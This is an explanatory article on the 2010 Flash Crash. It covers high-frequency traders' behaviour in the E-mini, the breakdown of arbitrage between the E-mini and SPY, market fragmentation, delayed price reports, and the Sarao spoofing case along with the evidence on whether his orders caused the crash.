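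Most of the sales to stub quotes were short sales, meaning that the seller did not own the shares. The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC (2010) staffs put the proportion at about 70% between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. Few speculators would knowingly sell short at one cent, since the price has almost no room left to fall. Some of these sales may have come from wholesalers. A wholesaler that sells on an exchange in its own name before buying the customer's shares may have to mark the sale as short, even though the customer owned the shares.

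### Why exchange-traded funds suffered most

The exchanges cancelled trades in 27% of ETFs, but in only about 1.4% of the roughly 7,000 other securities for which the staffs collected price quotes.

Market makers in a share ETF estimate its value by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. When they buy the ETF, they can protect themselves by selling those shares or a similar futures contract. Valuing the ETF and hedging it both become difficult when some of the share prices are absurd. If a fund holds 50 companies in equal dollar amounts and one of them shows a price of one cent, the fund's calculated value falls by 2%. For an ETF that trades at $50, that is an error of a dollar, far more than a market maker normally earns per share. Market makers who could no longer value the funds stopped quoting them, according to the September report.

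ETFs that track bond indexes generally avoided severe falls. This supports the explanation, because absurd share prices do not affect the calculated value of a bond fund. It also counts against the idea that ETFs fell mainly because two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, since most bond funds were presumably listed there too and should have had the same problem. Heavier selling of share ETFs may also have contributed, because institutions use them to get out of the market quickly and small investors place stop-loss orders on them. In May the CFTC and SEC staffs were still examining how much either kind of selling had mattered.

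### Why some firms took hours to return

Some firms resumed trading within seconds and others only after hours. A program could resume quickly if it restarted automatically once prices had calmed down. At other firms, a person had to restart it after checking whether the data were correct, what the firm now owned and how much it had lost. This could take a long time if the firm traded thousands of securities.

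A firm that had stopped trading had little reason to hurry back. Waiting another ten minutes would lose it only ten minutes of profit. If it was the first to return to a share that had no other buyers, it might have to deal with all the waiting sell orders alone, and the exchange might cancel its best purchases that evening. Each firm therefore had good reason to let others go first, which helps explain why some ETFs still traded at absurd prices well after the E-mini had begun to recover.

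## Account-level statistics on high-frequency traders

The firms that spoke to SEC staff described their own behaviour, mostly in shares. For the E-mini, Kirilenko and colleagues could check behaviour more directly, using the exchange's account records to compare how HFTs traded during the crash and on the three days before it. Finding that the HFTs had done something new on 6 May would be a reason to blame them, but if they followed their usual rules, one has to explain how those rules could contribute to a crash.

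The records cover 3 to 6 May, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:15 p.m. each day. They give the price and size of each trade, the time to the nearest second, the sequence of trades within that second, and which side was aggressive. On 6 May, 15,422 accounts traded about 5.1 million contracts in those hours, compared with a daily average of 11,875 accounts and 2.4 million contracts over the three earlier days.

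### How the study sorts accounts

Nobody in the E-mini has an official title such as "market maker", so Kirilenko and colleagues had to identify these traders from their trading. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never owned much. An account had to pass three tests, using only data from 3 to 5 May:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on at least one of the three days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the contracts it had traded that day.
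- Its position at the end of each minute typically differed from its end-of-day position by no more than 0.5% of the day's trading.

"Typically" here means the square root of the average squared difference over the day's 405 minutes, which gives extra weight to large differences. An account that traded 20,000 contracts every day could finish with a position of up to 1,000 contracts. During the day, its position could typically differ from that final position by no more than 100 contracts, and few investors or ordinary speculators would meet both limits.

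The study classifies the 16 accounts with the most trades as HFTs and the others, of which 179 traded on 6 May, as Market Makers (with capitals, because many other traders also make markets in the ordinary sense). On average, an HFT traded about 30 times as often as a Market Maker.

These two categories were already fixed before 6 May. If the study had sorted accounts by their trading on the day of the crash, an HFT that bought 20,000 contracts and kept them would have dropped out of the group, and the remaining HFTs would have looked cautious simply because of how they were chosen.

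Kirilenko and colleagues sorted all other accounts separately for each day. Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts were Small Traders. Larger accounts that ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume were Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers. The remaining 5,808 accounts on 6 May were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that probably includes many arbitrageurs. These labels are less reliable, since an investor who bought for the long term during the crash but changed her mind and sold an hour later would count as an Opportunistic Trader.

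The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but the main groups' membership doesn't seem very sensitive to them. In the 2011 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues gave the third limit as 1.5% and still classified 16 accounts as HFTs and 179 as slower intermediaries.

### The regression

The main test asks how many contracts a group buys or sells in a given second, depending on what it already holds and what the price has just done. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated this equation once for the HFTs and once for the Market Makers:

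Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + β₀Δpₜ + β₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + β₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

In words:

- Δyₜ is the number of contracts by which the group's combined holding changes in second t.
- α is a constant, the average change when all the other terms are zero.
- φΔyₜ₋₁ measures whether buying in one second tends to continue in the next.
- δyₜ₋₁ measures the effect of the existing holding. If δ is negative, the group tends to sell when it owns contracts and to buy when it has sold more than it owns.
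- Δpₜ is the price change in ticks. The 21 β coefficients give the number of contracts the group buys for each tick the price rises, in the same second and after a delay of one to 20 seconds.
- εₜ is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

On 3 to 5 May, the two groups responded to a one-tick price rise in quite different ways (negative numbers are sales):

| Time after the price rise | HFTs, contracts bought | Market Makers, contracts bought |
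|---|---|---|
| Same second | 32 | −14 |
| 1 second | 17 | −1 |
| 2 seconds | 8 | 2 |
| 3 seconds | 5 | 3 |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 3 |

The HFTs bought about 67 contracts over these five seconds and then sold roughly 40 between 10 and 20 seconds after the rise. When the price fell, they sold first and bought later. The Market Makers bought while the price fell and sold while it rose, as a textbook market maker does.

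Both groups also steadily reduced whatever they held. For the HFTs, δ was about −0.005, so they shed 0.5% of their holding each second. At that rate, if the price didn't change, they would halve their holding in a little over two minutes. The Market Makers would take about three minutes.

To see whether these habits changed in the crash, the researchers added a second set of coefficients for the fall, from 2:32:00 to 2:45:28, and a third for the recovery, from 2:45:33 to 3:08. Each added coefficient measures a difference from the group's normal behaviour, so a value near zero means the group traded as usual.

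### What changed during the fall

Only one of the 24 coefficients added for the fall was statistically significant for the HFTs, and only barely. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance. The HFTs' response to a price change in the same second was 31 contracts per tick in normal trading and 33 during the fall.

The Market Makers did change how they traded. They normally bought about 15 contracts in the same second for every tick the price fell, but during the crash they bought only about one. A second later they sold 11, when they would normally have traded almost none. Some of their buying came several seconds later, and Kirilenko and colleagues interpret the change as mostly a delay, but even a few seconds matter when the price is falling several ticks at a time.

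The fast traders kept to their normal pattern, while the slower ones no longer bought promptly as prices fell. This is roughly the opposite of the popular story of fast machines behaving erratically.

However, the absence of a significant change is weaker evidence than it sounds. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the estimates for that period are imprecise. The HFTs' same-second response could have dropped by about 13 contracts per tick, or risen by about 15, without the test detecting it. The equation also explains only about 2% of the second-to-second variation in the HFTs' holdings. It describes a few average tendencies of 16 accounts, and a firm could have changed its program considerably without visibly affecting those averages.

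The size of the holdings is more convincing. The HFTs' combined position never went much beyond 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. The sorting rules did not force these accounts to stay within their usual range on 6 May, but they did. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues write that without the dates and prices on their graphs, a reader could not tell from the HFTs' holdings which day the crash happened.

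The finding of unchanged behaviour also applies only to the fall. In the recovery, HFTs sold about nine contracts in the same second for each tick the price rose, whereas previously they had bought 31. Selling to people who wanted to buy is closer to traditional market making. So the HFTs could trade differently, or at least the combined effect of their programs could change quickly when the market did.

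In the 2011 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues estimated that the HFTs made more money on 6 May than on the earlier days, while the slower intermediaries had large losses during the crash. These estimates assume that every account started the day with no position. Speed probably explains much of the difference between the two groups. In the lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) reports that the HFTs' profits disappear if their trades are repriced at the prices one second later.

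### Why an unchanged rule can still feed a crash

To see what the HFTs were doing with this speed, Kirilenko and colleagues looked at the moments when the best buying price was about to drop. They took the last 100 contracts that traded at the old price and the first 100 at the new one, and calculated how much of the aggressive selling came from HFTs:

| HFTs' share of aggressive sales | 3–5 May | 6 May |
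|---|---|---|
| All sales at the best buying price | 34% | 26% |
| Last 100 contracts before a price fall | 55% | 39% |
| First 100 contracts after a price fall | 15% | 15% |

HFTs were therefore much more active than usual just before the price moved, and then they largely stopped selling aggressively. Their resting orders followed the opposite pattern. On 3 to 5 May, HFTs supplied 27% of the resting buy orders filled just before a price fall and 38% of those filled just after it, so they were unusually good at avoiding the last purchases at the old price.

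The 2014 version gives a hypothetical example of how this earns money. Suppose buy orders for only 100 contracts are left at 1,000.00 and people are still selling. HFTs quickly sell 100 contracts to those buyers, then place their own buy orders one tick lower, at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back the 100 contracts there and make $1,250 between them. If it stops, they try to buy the contracts back at the price they sold them for.

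In a calm market this rule does little harm. The last 100 contracts were about to disappear anyway, so the price falls only a few milliseconds early, and hundreds of buy orders are waiting one tick lower. The main losers are slower traders who did not cancel their orders in time.

The same rule has a larger effect when the order book is thin, because with fewer orders at each price the market more often reaches the point where only 100 contracts are left. The 2014 version counts 4,062 falls in the best buying price over the three days before the crash, or about 1,350 a day, and 4,377 on 6 May alone. An HFT program that responded to every fall in the same way would have done so about three times as often on 6 May as on an average day of the previous three.

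Kirilenko and colleagues also argued that this behaviour makes the order book thinner. Slower market makers keep losing money on orders they fail to cancel, so they hold less inventory and leave sooner when the market becomes volatile, which gives the HFTs more nearly empty price levels to trade against. The argument is plausible and fits the Market Makers' losses, but the researchers could not measure the cost to slower traders because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data. The table is also some evidence against a special role for HFTs on 6 May itself, when their share of the last sales before a price fall dropped from 55% to 39% and Opportunistic Traders accounted for most of the difference.

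The HFTs' normal inventory rule is enough to explain their aggressive sale of about 2,000 contracts in the four minutes from 2:41. They held 3,300 contracts by then, and at their usual rate of selling 0.5% of their remaining inventory each second, they would have sold around 2,300 in four minutes. This is only a rough check because it leaves out the price terms, which would probably have added to the sales.

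How HFTs sell also matters. In the 2014 analysis, they reduced their holdings mainly with aggressive orders, while Market Makers used aggressive and resting orders about equally. At the start of the day, an aggressive sale of 2,000 contracts would have used up less than 2% of the resting buy orders in the E-mini book. At 2:45:28, the same sale would have been nearly twice the size of all the remaining buy orders. The actual sale took place between these extremes.

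The HFTs followed the same inventory rule throughout. They helped the big seller by buying from it until about 2:41, and afterwards competed with it for the same buyers.

The HFTs could not have stopped the crash by holding slightly larger positions. To absorb the 30,000 contracts that lasting buyers did not take, they would have had to hold more than seven times their usual maximum while the price was collapsing. Kyle concluded that their inventories were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

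### From "exacerbated" to "did not change"

The study's account of the HFTs' role in the crash changed between versions. In May 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that HFTs did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility". In May 2014, they wrote that HFTs "did not cause" the crash "but contributed to it". The summary of the 2017 journal version contains no such criticism and states that the HFTs' trading pattern "did not change when prices fell". The title also became more cautious, changing from "The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market" to "High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market".

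The wording changed more than the findings between the 2011 and 2017 versions. The 2011 version already stated that HFTs had not changed their behaviour, and the 2017 version still mentions that their sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with significant further price falls. Kyle's slides from November 2014 contain both claims. They are compatible because the first compares the HFTs with their own past and the second concerns their effect on the price, and HFTs could trade as usual yet worsen a fall in unusual conditions.

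But some of the interpretation changed. The 2014 version describes the drop in the HFTs' share of the last sales, from 55% to 39%, as one of several "significant changes" in their trading patterns. By 2017 the researchers considered the same numbers "qualitatively similar" to those of the earlier days. In 2011 they also thought that the Market Makers as a group had not significantly altered their strategies as the price fell, but the later test showed that the group had.

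In the 2017 version, Kirilenko and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim from the regression. Second-by-second correlations cannot distinguish HFTs selling in response to a falling price from HFTs causing the fall by selling. "Exacerbated" is a causal claim, so it needs other evidence. The best evidence is probably the mechanics of the order book, since aggressively selling 2,000 contracts must use up buy orders for 2,000 contracts. How much further the price fell as a result is unknown.

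### Orders that never traded

The data include only completed trades, which is their biggest limitation. If an HFT normally kept buy orders for 500 contracts a few ticks below the market and cancelled them all at 2:44 on 6 May, its holdings would not change, so the regression would have no direct record of the decision. Yet cancellations like this could be what emptied the order book. The study is good evidence that HFTs' completed trades followed their usual pattern, but much weaker evidence that HFTs kept offering to buy.

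The study also has smaller gaps. The researchers published only group totals to protect the firms' confidentiality, so readers can't tell whether some of the 16 HFTs stopped trading while others traded more. The data record times only to the second, but HFTs act within milliseconds. The study covers one product on four days, including a single crash. In 2014 the researchers thought others would probably never be able to check the results independently, because the source data are confidential.

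### Other flash crashes

*High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, a 2020 working paper from Frankfurt by Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, fills some of these gaps and reaches a much harsher conclusion. It examines 37 large companies whose shares traded on the Paris exchange in 2013. The data contain every order from arrival to execution or cancellation, timed to the microsecond.

They found 148 flash crashes by dividing the price's estimated trend over a short window by its estimated volatility. A large negative result means that the price fell more steadily than its normal jitter would explain. On 25 June 2013, for example, shares in the engineering company Technip lost 2.35% in 15 minutes around noon and then partly recovered. No ten-second price move during that fall was unusually large, but nearly all of them were downward. These crashes were much smaller than the one on 6 May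 2010, and none of them triggered the exchange's safeguards.

The French market regulator sorted the traders into three groups, mainly by how quickly and how often they cancelled orders. Pure HFT firms made 21% of the trades, investment banks with HFT activity made 61%, and everyone else made 18%. The data also record whether a firm was trading for itself, for a client, or as a market maker under an agreement with the exchange, which rewarded such firms for providing liquidity.

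Bellia and colleagues found that most of the crashes started with selling by the investment banks and their clients. The official market makers then made the crashes worse, especially when several shares crashed at once. Market makers at investment banks began to sell, while those at pure HFT firms contributed mainly through changes to their quotes. Slower traders bought the shares at a discount. The researchers present this as the opposite of the finding that HFTs did not change their behaviour on 6 May.

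The contradiction is smaller than it appears, partly because "HFT" means different things in the two studies. A bank that sells a large block of shares very quickly for a client counts as an HFT in the French data. In the E-mini study it would probably count as a Fundamental Seller or an Opportunistic Trader, since its position doesn't return to zero. If the mutual fund had sold through such a bank on 6 May, its sale might have counted as high-frequency selling under the French labels. The pure HFT firms match the 16 E-mini accounts more closely, and in France they contributed mainly through quotes, which the E-mini data do not contain.

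The French study is also limited because it includes only episodes in which the price fell steadily and far. If HFTs sometimes buy enough to stop a fall early, those episodes never enter the sample. The results therefore show how HFTs trade during crashes, but not how many crashes HFTs prevent.

Studies that select their cases differently get milder results. According to Bellia and colleagues, a 2018 study by Brogaard and others found that HFTs on average supplied liquidity during extreme ten-second price moves, but switched to taking it when several shares moved sharply at the same time. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) found that HFTs tend to trade in the same direction as large institutional orders while these are being filled.

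The worst case in both the French study and Brogaard's is a sharp move in many securities at once. A market maker can easily take on one falling share if she can hedge by selling something similar, but this is much harder when everything is falling. Almost everything was falling on 6 May, so it is less surprising that the HFTs were selling E-minis by 2:41.

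## Competing reconstructions and the spoofing case

In the official account, cross-market arbitrage worked on 6 May and moved part of the shortage of buyers from Chicago to New York. Researchers with finer data have since disputed this, and some think arbitrage failed when the seller most needed it. Other critics blame the number of competing share exchanges, late price data, or a trader in London who filled the E-mini order book with orders he meant to cancel.

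### Whether arbitrage kept working

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down. They used order-book data sampled every 25 milliseconds and Waddell & Reed's private record of its sale. According to *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), they place the breakdown at about 2:44:27, a minute before the five-second pause, and the return to normal prices at about 2:53:33.

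When arbitrage works, someone selling E-minis in Chicago also benefits from people who want to buy SPY, or any of the 500 shares, in New York. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the buyers already in the E-mini market, and each sale pushes the price down further. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that at the widest point the E-mini was on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. With the index near 1,100, a trader who bought E-minis and sold SPY could have locked in about 11 points, or $550 a contract. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a gap almost at once.

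The official figures seem to contradict this, but the two sides are mostly describing different minutes. In the official figures, SPY fell slightly more than the E-mini between 2:41 and 2:45:27, as one would expect if arbitrage was tying the two prices together. Aldrich and colleagues found the largest gaps later, shortly after 2:46:30, when prices were generally recovering. For about three minutes, SPY buyers paid five or more index points above the E-mini price. The two sides do disagree about the last minute before the pause.

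Aldrich and colleagues have some evidence on that minute. For every millisecond in which the E-mini's price changed, they counted the orders that traders added to or removed from SPY's order book on Nasdaq just before and after. SPY's orders usually shift in the same direction as the E-mini, and on 6 May this took at least seven or eight milliseconds. Light needs almost four to cover the distance between the two markets. SPY traders kept reacting this way until the pause, when the reaction disappeared until about 2:55.

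So in the minute before the pause, SPY traders were still following the E-mini, although by Menkveld and Yueshen's timing arbitrage had already failed. Both can be true, because a trader can react to a price without doing any arbitrage. If a market maker in SPY sees the E-mini fall, she can cancel her buy order and place a lower one. SPY's price then follows the E-mini down, but nobody in New York has taken on the risk that the seller in Chicago wants to shed. The matching falls are therefore weaker evidence of working arbitrage than they appear.

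Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs passed up a profit of $550 a contract because they had no room to add to their positions. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 E-minis at 1,120, sells an equal amount of SPY, and both fall by 50 index points. It has lost $2.5 million on the futures and made $2.5 million on SPY, so it has no net loss. But the firm that clears its futures trades sees a large losing position and may refuse to let it grow. In an ordinary market, prices go up and down and the arbitrageur can soon unwind. On 6 May prices moved in only one direction for several minutes, and new arbitrageurs with unused limits needed time to arrive. This explanation is a conjecture, since Aldrich and colleagues had no data on individual accounts, but it closely resembles what market makers said about their own limits.

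Arbitrage also hurts some investors when it works. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi (2012) found that it passes shocks in the price of an ETF on to the shares the ETF holds, which makes those shares more volatile. They also found evidence consistent with ETFs having helped to carry the shock from futures to shares on 6 May. Arbitrage spreads a large sale over more buyers, so the seller in Chicago loses less, and people who own shares in New York lose more, than if arbitrage had stopped.

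The breakdown cannot have started the steep fall, which began more than three minutes before 2:44:27. It might help explain the final 1.7% drop in fifteen seconds, and it probably explains why the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Yueshen thinks price gaps between trading venues could give investors an early warning.

### What the sale cost

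Menkveld and Yueshen used the record of the sale to estimate that the seller overpaid by between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, as Yueshen reports for INSEAD Knowledge. That is about 2.4% to 5.6% of the $4.1 billion order, or 26 to 61 index points on each contract. The market would have had to fall by that much afterwards for the hedge to break even.

The gap between the E-mini and SPY explains only part of this cost. If all 75,000 contracts had sold for 1% less than the equivalent SPY shares, the loss would have been about $41 million, less than half of the lower estimate. Most of the cost probably came from the fall in both markets, so the estimates are best read as the cost of selling quickly in a crash, including the effect of broken arbitrage.

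The firm could not know the cost in advance, so a high cost doesn't prove that its decision was irrational. A seller can rely on arbitrage to find buyers elsewhere nearly all the time.

But the gap between the E-mini and SPY does weaken one excuse for ignoring the price, which is that a fixed price limit could have left the firm without a hedge in a genuine panic. A limit on the gap probably would not have done so. If bad news arrives and both prices fall, the gap stays small and the program keeps selling. If the E-mini alone is unusually cheap, the program waits. Both prices were public, and the program sold over half of its contracts after the pause, when the gap was widest. With this limit, it might have waited a few minutes and sold at better prices.

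This would not have helped much before 2:44, when the two prices were falling together, but it suggests the firm could have protected itself better at little cost, even without knowing who else was trading.

### Shares that trade in many places

The E-mini traded on one platform, but in 2010 the shares of a typical large company traded on many. The NYSE handled 79% of the trading in its listed shares in 2005 but only 25% by 2009, according to the SEC staff's *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2013).

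Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, asked whether this scattering, called fragmentation, explains which securities were most affected, but took no view on what set off the crash. He measured fragmentation both by how widely a security's trading volume was spread across venues and by how many venues were quoting the best price. Securities that were more fragmented before the crash had disproportionately large price moves on 6 May.

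His explanation is that fragmentation makes each exchange's order book thinner. Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $39.90. If all their orders are on one exchange, a seller can sell 1,000 shares there at that price. If the orders are split evenly across ten exchanges, she can still get $39.90 for every share if her order reaches all ten. But if it reaches only three, she sells 300 shares at $39.90 and the other 700 at lower prices there. In normal conditions the links between exchanges work well enough that this rarely matters. But on 6 May some exchanges were bypassing NYSE Arca, and the NYSE was switching shares to slower trading.

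The ten exchanges may also have fewer buyers than they seem to. The SEC staff describe a study of large London shares by van Kervel, who found that trades on the busiest venues led to quick cancellations on the others. This suggests that traders post the same order in several places and cancel the copies once one trades. If so, adding up the order books counts some buyers several times.

Fragmentation is not harmful in general. Most of the European studies in the SEC's review found that trading became cheaper when new exchanges competed with the old ones, but these studies covered long, mostly calm periods in markets much less fragmented than those in the United States.

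Madhavan's result is a correlation with other possible explanations. Trading was more fragmented in the shares of larger companies and in shares that institutions often traded with sweep orders, which aggressively take the available orders on several exchanges at once. Aggressive selling by institutions might have caused some of the damage that he attributes to market structure.

ETFs are the hardest case for Madhavan's explanation, because they were less fragmented than other shares yet suffered most. Like the market makers whom SEC staff interviewed, he blames absurd share prices, which made the funds hard to value. This is convincing, but it means that fragmentation explains what happened to ETFs only indirectly, at best. It may still explain much of the difference among ordinary shares.

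### Whether the program sold aggressively

The data firm Nanex disputed a more basic part of the official account, claiming that the Sell Algorithm never sold aggressively. If so, the program used up none of the resting buy orders, and other traders must have emptied the order book.

The program sold 35,000 contracts before the 2:45 pause and 40,000 after it. By the official count, aggressive orders accounted for about 51% of the first group and about 60% of the second, or roughly 18,000 and 24,000 contracts. The official count deserves more weight because the exchange's records show which account made each trade and which side was aggressive. Aldrich and colleagues also describe the program as using both aggressive and passive orders.

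Even if true, Nanex's claim would not rule out the program as a cause. If a pension fund that wants 500 contracts buys them from the Sell Algorithm's resting order, the next seller has one fewer buyer. A program that sells 35,000 contracts through resting orders still uses up 35,000 contracts' worth of demand, though more gently than an aggressive seller would, because it has to wait whenever nobody wants to buy.

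### Late price data

Nanex also reported that NYSE quotes reached the public late. According to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*, one hypothesis based on Nanex's data is that high-frequency traders overloaded exchanges with large batches of orders priced too far from the market to trade. The purpose of such orders is unknown, although some people suspect they were meant to slow down competitors.

Message overload is a poor explanation for the E-mini's fall. Aldrich and colleagues compared the contract's message traffic during the Flash Crash with that of 9 August 2011, the CME's busiest day for messages. Traffic was high before and during the crash, but the largest burst on either day came at about 2:20 on the August day, and trading stayed orderly. The comparison covers only the CME, so it does not rule out problems at the NYSE.

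Aldrich and colleagues did find another delay. When a wholesaler or dark pool trades a share outside an exchange, it reports the trade to a facility run with FINRA, which adds it to the public record of prices. About 18% of SPY's volume on 6 May came through these facilities. From 2:42:45 some of the reports arrived late, and the delay grew steadily. The rules at the time required firms to mark a report as late only after 90 seconds, so the marks did not appear until 2:46:18, when the delay reached that limit.

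For three and a half minutes, late reports made old prices look current. If SPY was trading at $109, a report of a $111 sale from a minute earlier would make the price appear to jump two dollars and fall straight back. Aldrich and colleagues divided 34 trading days into quarter-second intervals and looked for those in which SPY's highest and lowest prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on 6 May, all after the delays began, and one on each of six other days.

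A program with a check for bad data might well have stopped when it saw this. But the regulators had already answered theories of this kind fairly well, since most firms that provided liquidity used private feeds and mainly blamed the speed of the price moves. The timing is also a problem because the steep fall started at 2:41, before these reports became noticeably late.

Aldrich and colleagues are not quite consistent about when the recovery began. In their introduction, they write that it began immediately after the late reports received their marks, at 2:46:18. Later they write that the market turned upwards about 15 seconds after E-mini trading resumed, at roughly 2:45:48, when the late reports briefly stopped. If the second time is right, the marks came half a minute too late to have caused the recovery. The brief gap in the reports could still have helped, or the reports and the price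 could both have been responding to calmer trading. Aldrich and colleagues call these ideas preliminary and say that the delays could have been a symptom of the crash.

### Navinder Sarao's program

In April 2015, the US government accused Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to the crash. Sarao traded E-minis from London as the only employee of his own company. Neither 2010 report had mentioned him.

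The accusation was spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he had a commercial trading program modified to place four to six very large sell orders, one tick apart, starting at least three or four ticks above the lowest asking price. The program moved all of the orders with the market, which kept them close enough for other traders to see but nearly always too far away to be filled.

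Many traders compare the number of visible buy and sell orders to guess where the price is going. When they saw thousands of extra contracts for sale, some would sell or lower their bids. Sarao typically sold real contracts while the program was on and bought them back at a lower price. He then switched it off and bought more contracts, which he sold as the price rebounded. His intent is unusually clear because he put it in writing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) quotes a February 2009 email in which he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

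On 6 May he first ran the program at 10:20 a.m., for six minutes. His longest run was from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. It began with five orders totaling 3,000 contracts, and at about 2:13 he added a sixth, which brought the total to 3,600, worth about $200 million. During this run, his orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders, and the program changed or replaced them over 19,000 times.

When he switched it off at 2:40, his 3,600 contracts were almost equal to "the entire buy-side" of the order book. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because the CFTC counted only the visible order book, which covers ten price levels. Ten minutes earlier, the full book held $2.65 billion in buy orders, about thirteen times the value of his fake sell orders.

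Sarao also placed orders by hand. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he entered 135 sell orders for 188 or 289 contracts each, and cancelled 132 of them before any part had traded. The orders totalled 32,046 contracts but were never all in the book at once. He typically cancelled such orders within two seconds. If each lasted that long, they were in the book for at most four and a half of those 72 minutes.

### The charges and the plea

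In its civil complaint, the CFTC accused Sarao of manipulation, attempted manipulation, spoofing and using a manipulative device. The National Law Review reported that the Department of Justice accused him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and manipulation. He pleaded guilty on 9 November 2016, according to the National Law Review's *Flash Crash Derivatives Trader Navinder Singh Sarao Settles Spoofing Case*. The plea covered one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*.

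He settled the civil case in the same month. The CFTC (2016) announced a penalty of $25.7 million, the repayment of $12.9 million in profits, and a permanent ban on trading. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him in the criminal case to a year of home detention and the time he had already served, which was about four months in a British prison.

Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least twelve days, including 6 May. The law that specifically bans spoofing only took effect in July 2011, so the court relied on the older ban on manipulation for 6 May.

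None of this is a finding that he caused the Flash Crash. The CFTC claimed in its complaint that his orders contributed to conditions that caused the E-mini to fall 3.61% between 12:17 and 2:40, before the steep part of the crash. In its press release, the CFTC (2015) went further and linked the same conditions to the crash itself. In the order that settled the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The court cited the 2010 preliminary report, which had connected such an imbalance to the sudden loss of liquidity.

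Sarao could speak to his own intent, but his admission adds little on this point because he had no special knowledge of why thousands of other traders bought or sold. The settlement also forbade him from publicly denying the allegations.

### Whether his orders could have caused the crash

Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the visible E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. They found that sell orders far outnumbered buy orders in the half-hour before the crash, but only from about the fifth price level outwards. This fits Sarao's method. However, several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances, and no crash followed.

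They then estimated how much such an imbalance usually moves the price, with data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011:

rₜ = β₀ + β₁dₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here rₜ is the price change over five seconds, in basis points (hundredths of a percent), and dₜ₋₁ is the number of sell orders minus the number of buy orders at certain price levels over the previous five seconds. β₀ is a constant, and εₜ is the unexplained remainder. The unit of d is 2,400 contracts, a typical total for Sarao's program, so β₁ is the effect of adding one set of his orders. If fake sell orders push the price down, β₁ should be negative.

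| Price levels | β₁, all 34 days | β₁, without 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 2–3 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 4–7 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| 8–10 | −0.010 | −0.006 |

Sarao mostly used levels 4 to 7. The effect at those levels is negative, as the government claimed, but it is only 0.0135 of a basis point and loses statistical significance when 6 May is excluded. Aldrich and colleagues compare it with the crash's price fall of about 500 basis points and conclude that it is "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash.

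That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a five-second effect against a fall that took minutes, and his program ran continuously for 143 minutes. If the effect repeated every five seconds throughout, it would add up to about 23 basis points, or nearer 30 (0.3%) for the larger orders he used that day. That is no longer negligible, but the E-mini fell 3.61% during the same period, so his orders would explain less than a tenth of even that earlier decline.

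The government's evidence on how much these orders normally moved the price is roughly consistent with the equation, which comes from a researcher who doubts the government's case. According to the consent order, the program was on for about seven minutes at a time, and the price dropped by more than one tick on average while it was on. One tick was about 1.6 basis points at the E-mini's average price over those years, and the equation predicts a drop of about 1.1 basis points over seven minutes.

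The order of events also counts against the claim that Sarao caused the crash. The CFTC claimed that the price typically rebounded when he switched the program off, but on 6 May he switched it off at 2:40 and the market collapsed a minute later. He went on placing manual orders until 2:45, but these were smaller and usually gone within seconds. The program was also in use on at least 442 days, by the CFTC's count, and only one of them had a Flash Crash.

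All of this concerns the usual effect of his orders, which may have been larger on 6 May. An imbalance that moves the price by a tick when the order book is deep may move it much further when the book is thin. His orders may also have persuaded some buyers to leave the market, and by 2:45 the loss of a few more buyers could have mattered a great deal. The effect looks stronger when 6 May is included, which fits this possibility. But it fits equally well with the view of Aldrich and colleagues, who think that he happened to be spoofing heavily on a day when prices fell for other reasons. One crash is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out a larger effect that day.

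They also argue that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him. Two days earlier, he had run the program 31 times and made $876,823, and the market had behaved normally. Foreseeability mattered because US sentencing guidelines for wire fraud count the financial harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

### What deception does to the usual explanation

The court found that Sarao's program made him at least $9.7 million, and the CFTC put his total E-mini profits at about $40 million. But the program worked by deceiving other traders, so it was not locally rational in the sense of serving a legitimate aim. Therefore, not every participant on 6 May followed a legitimate rule. There may also have been other spoofers who were never caught.

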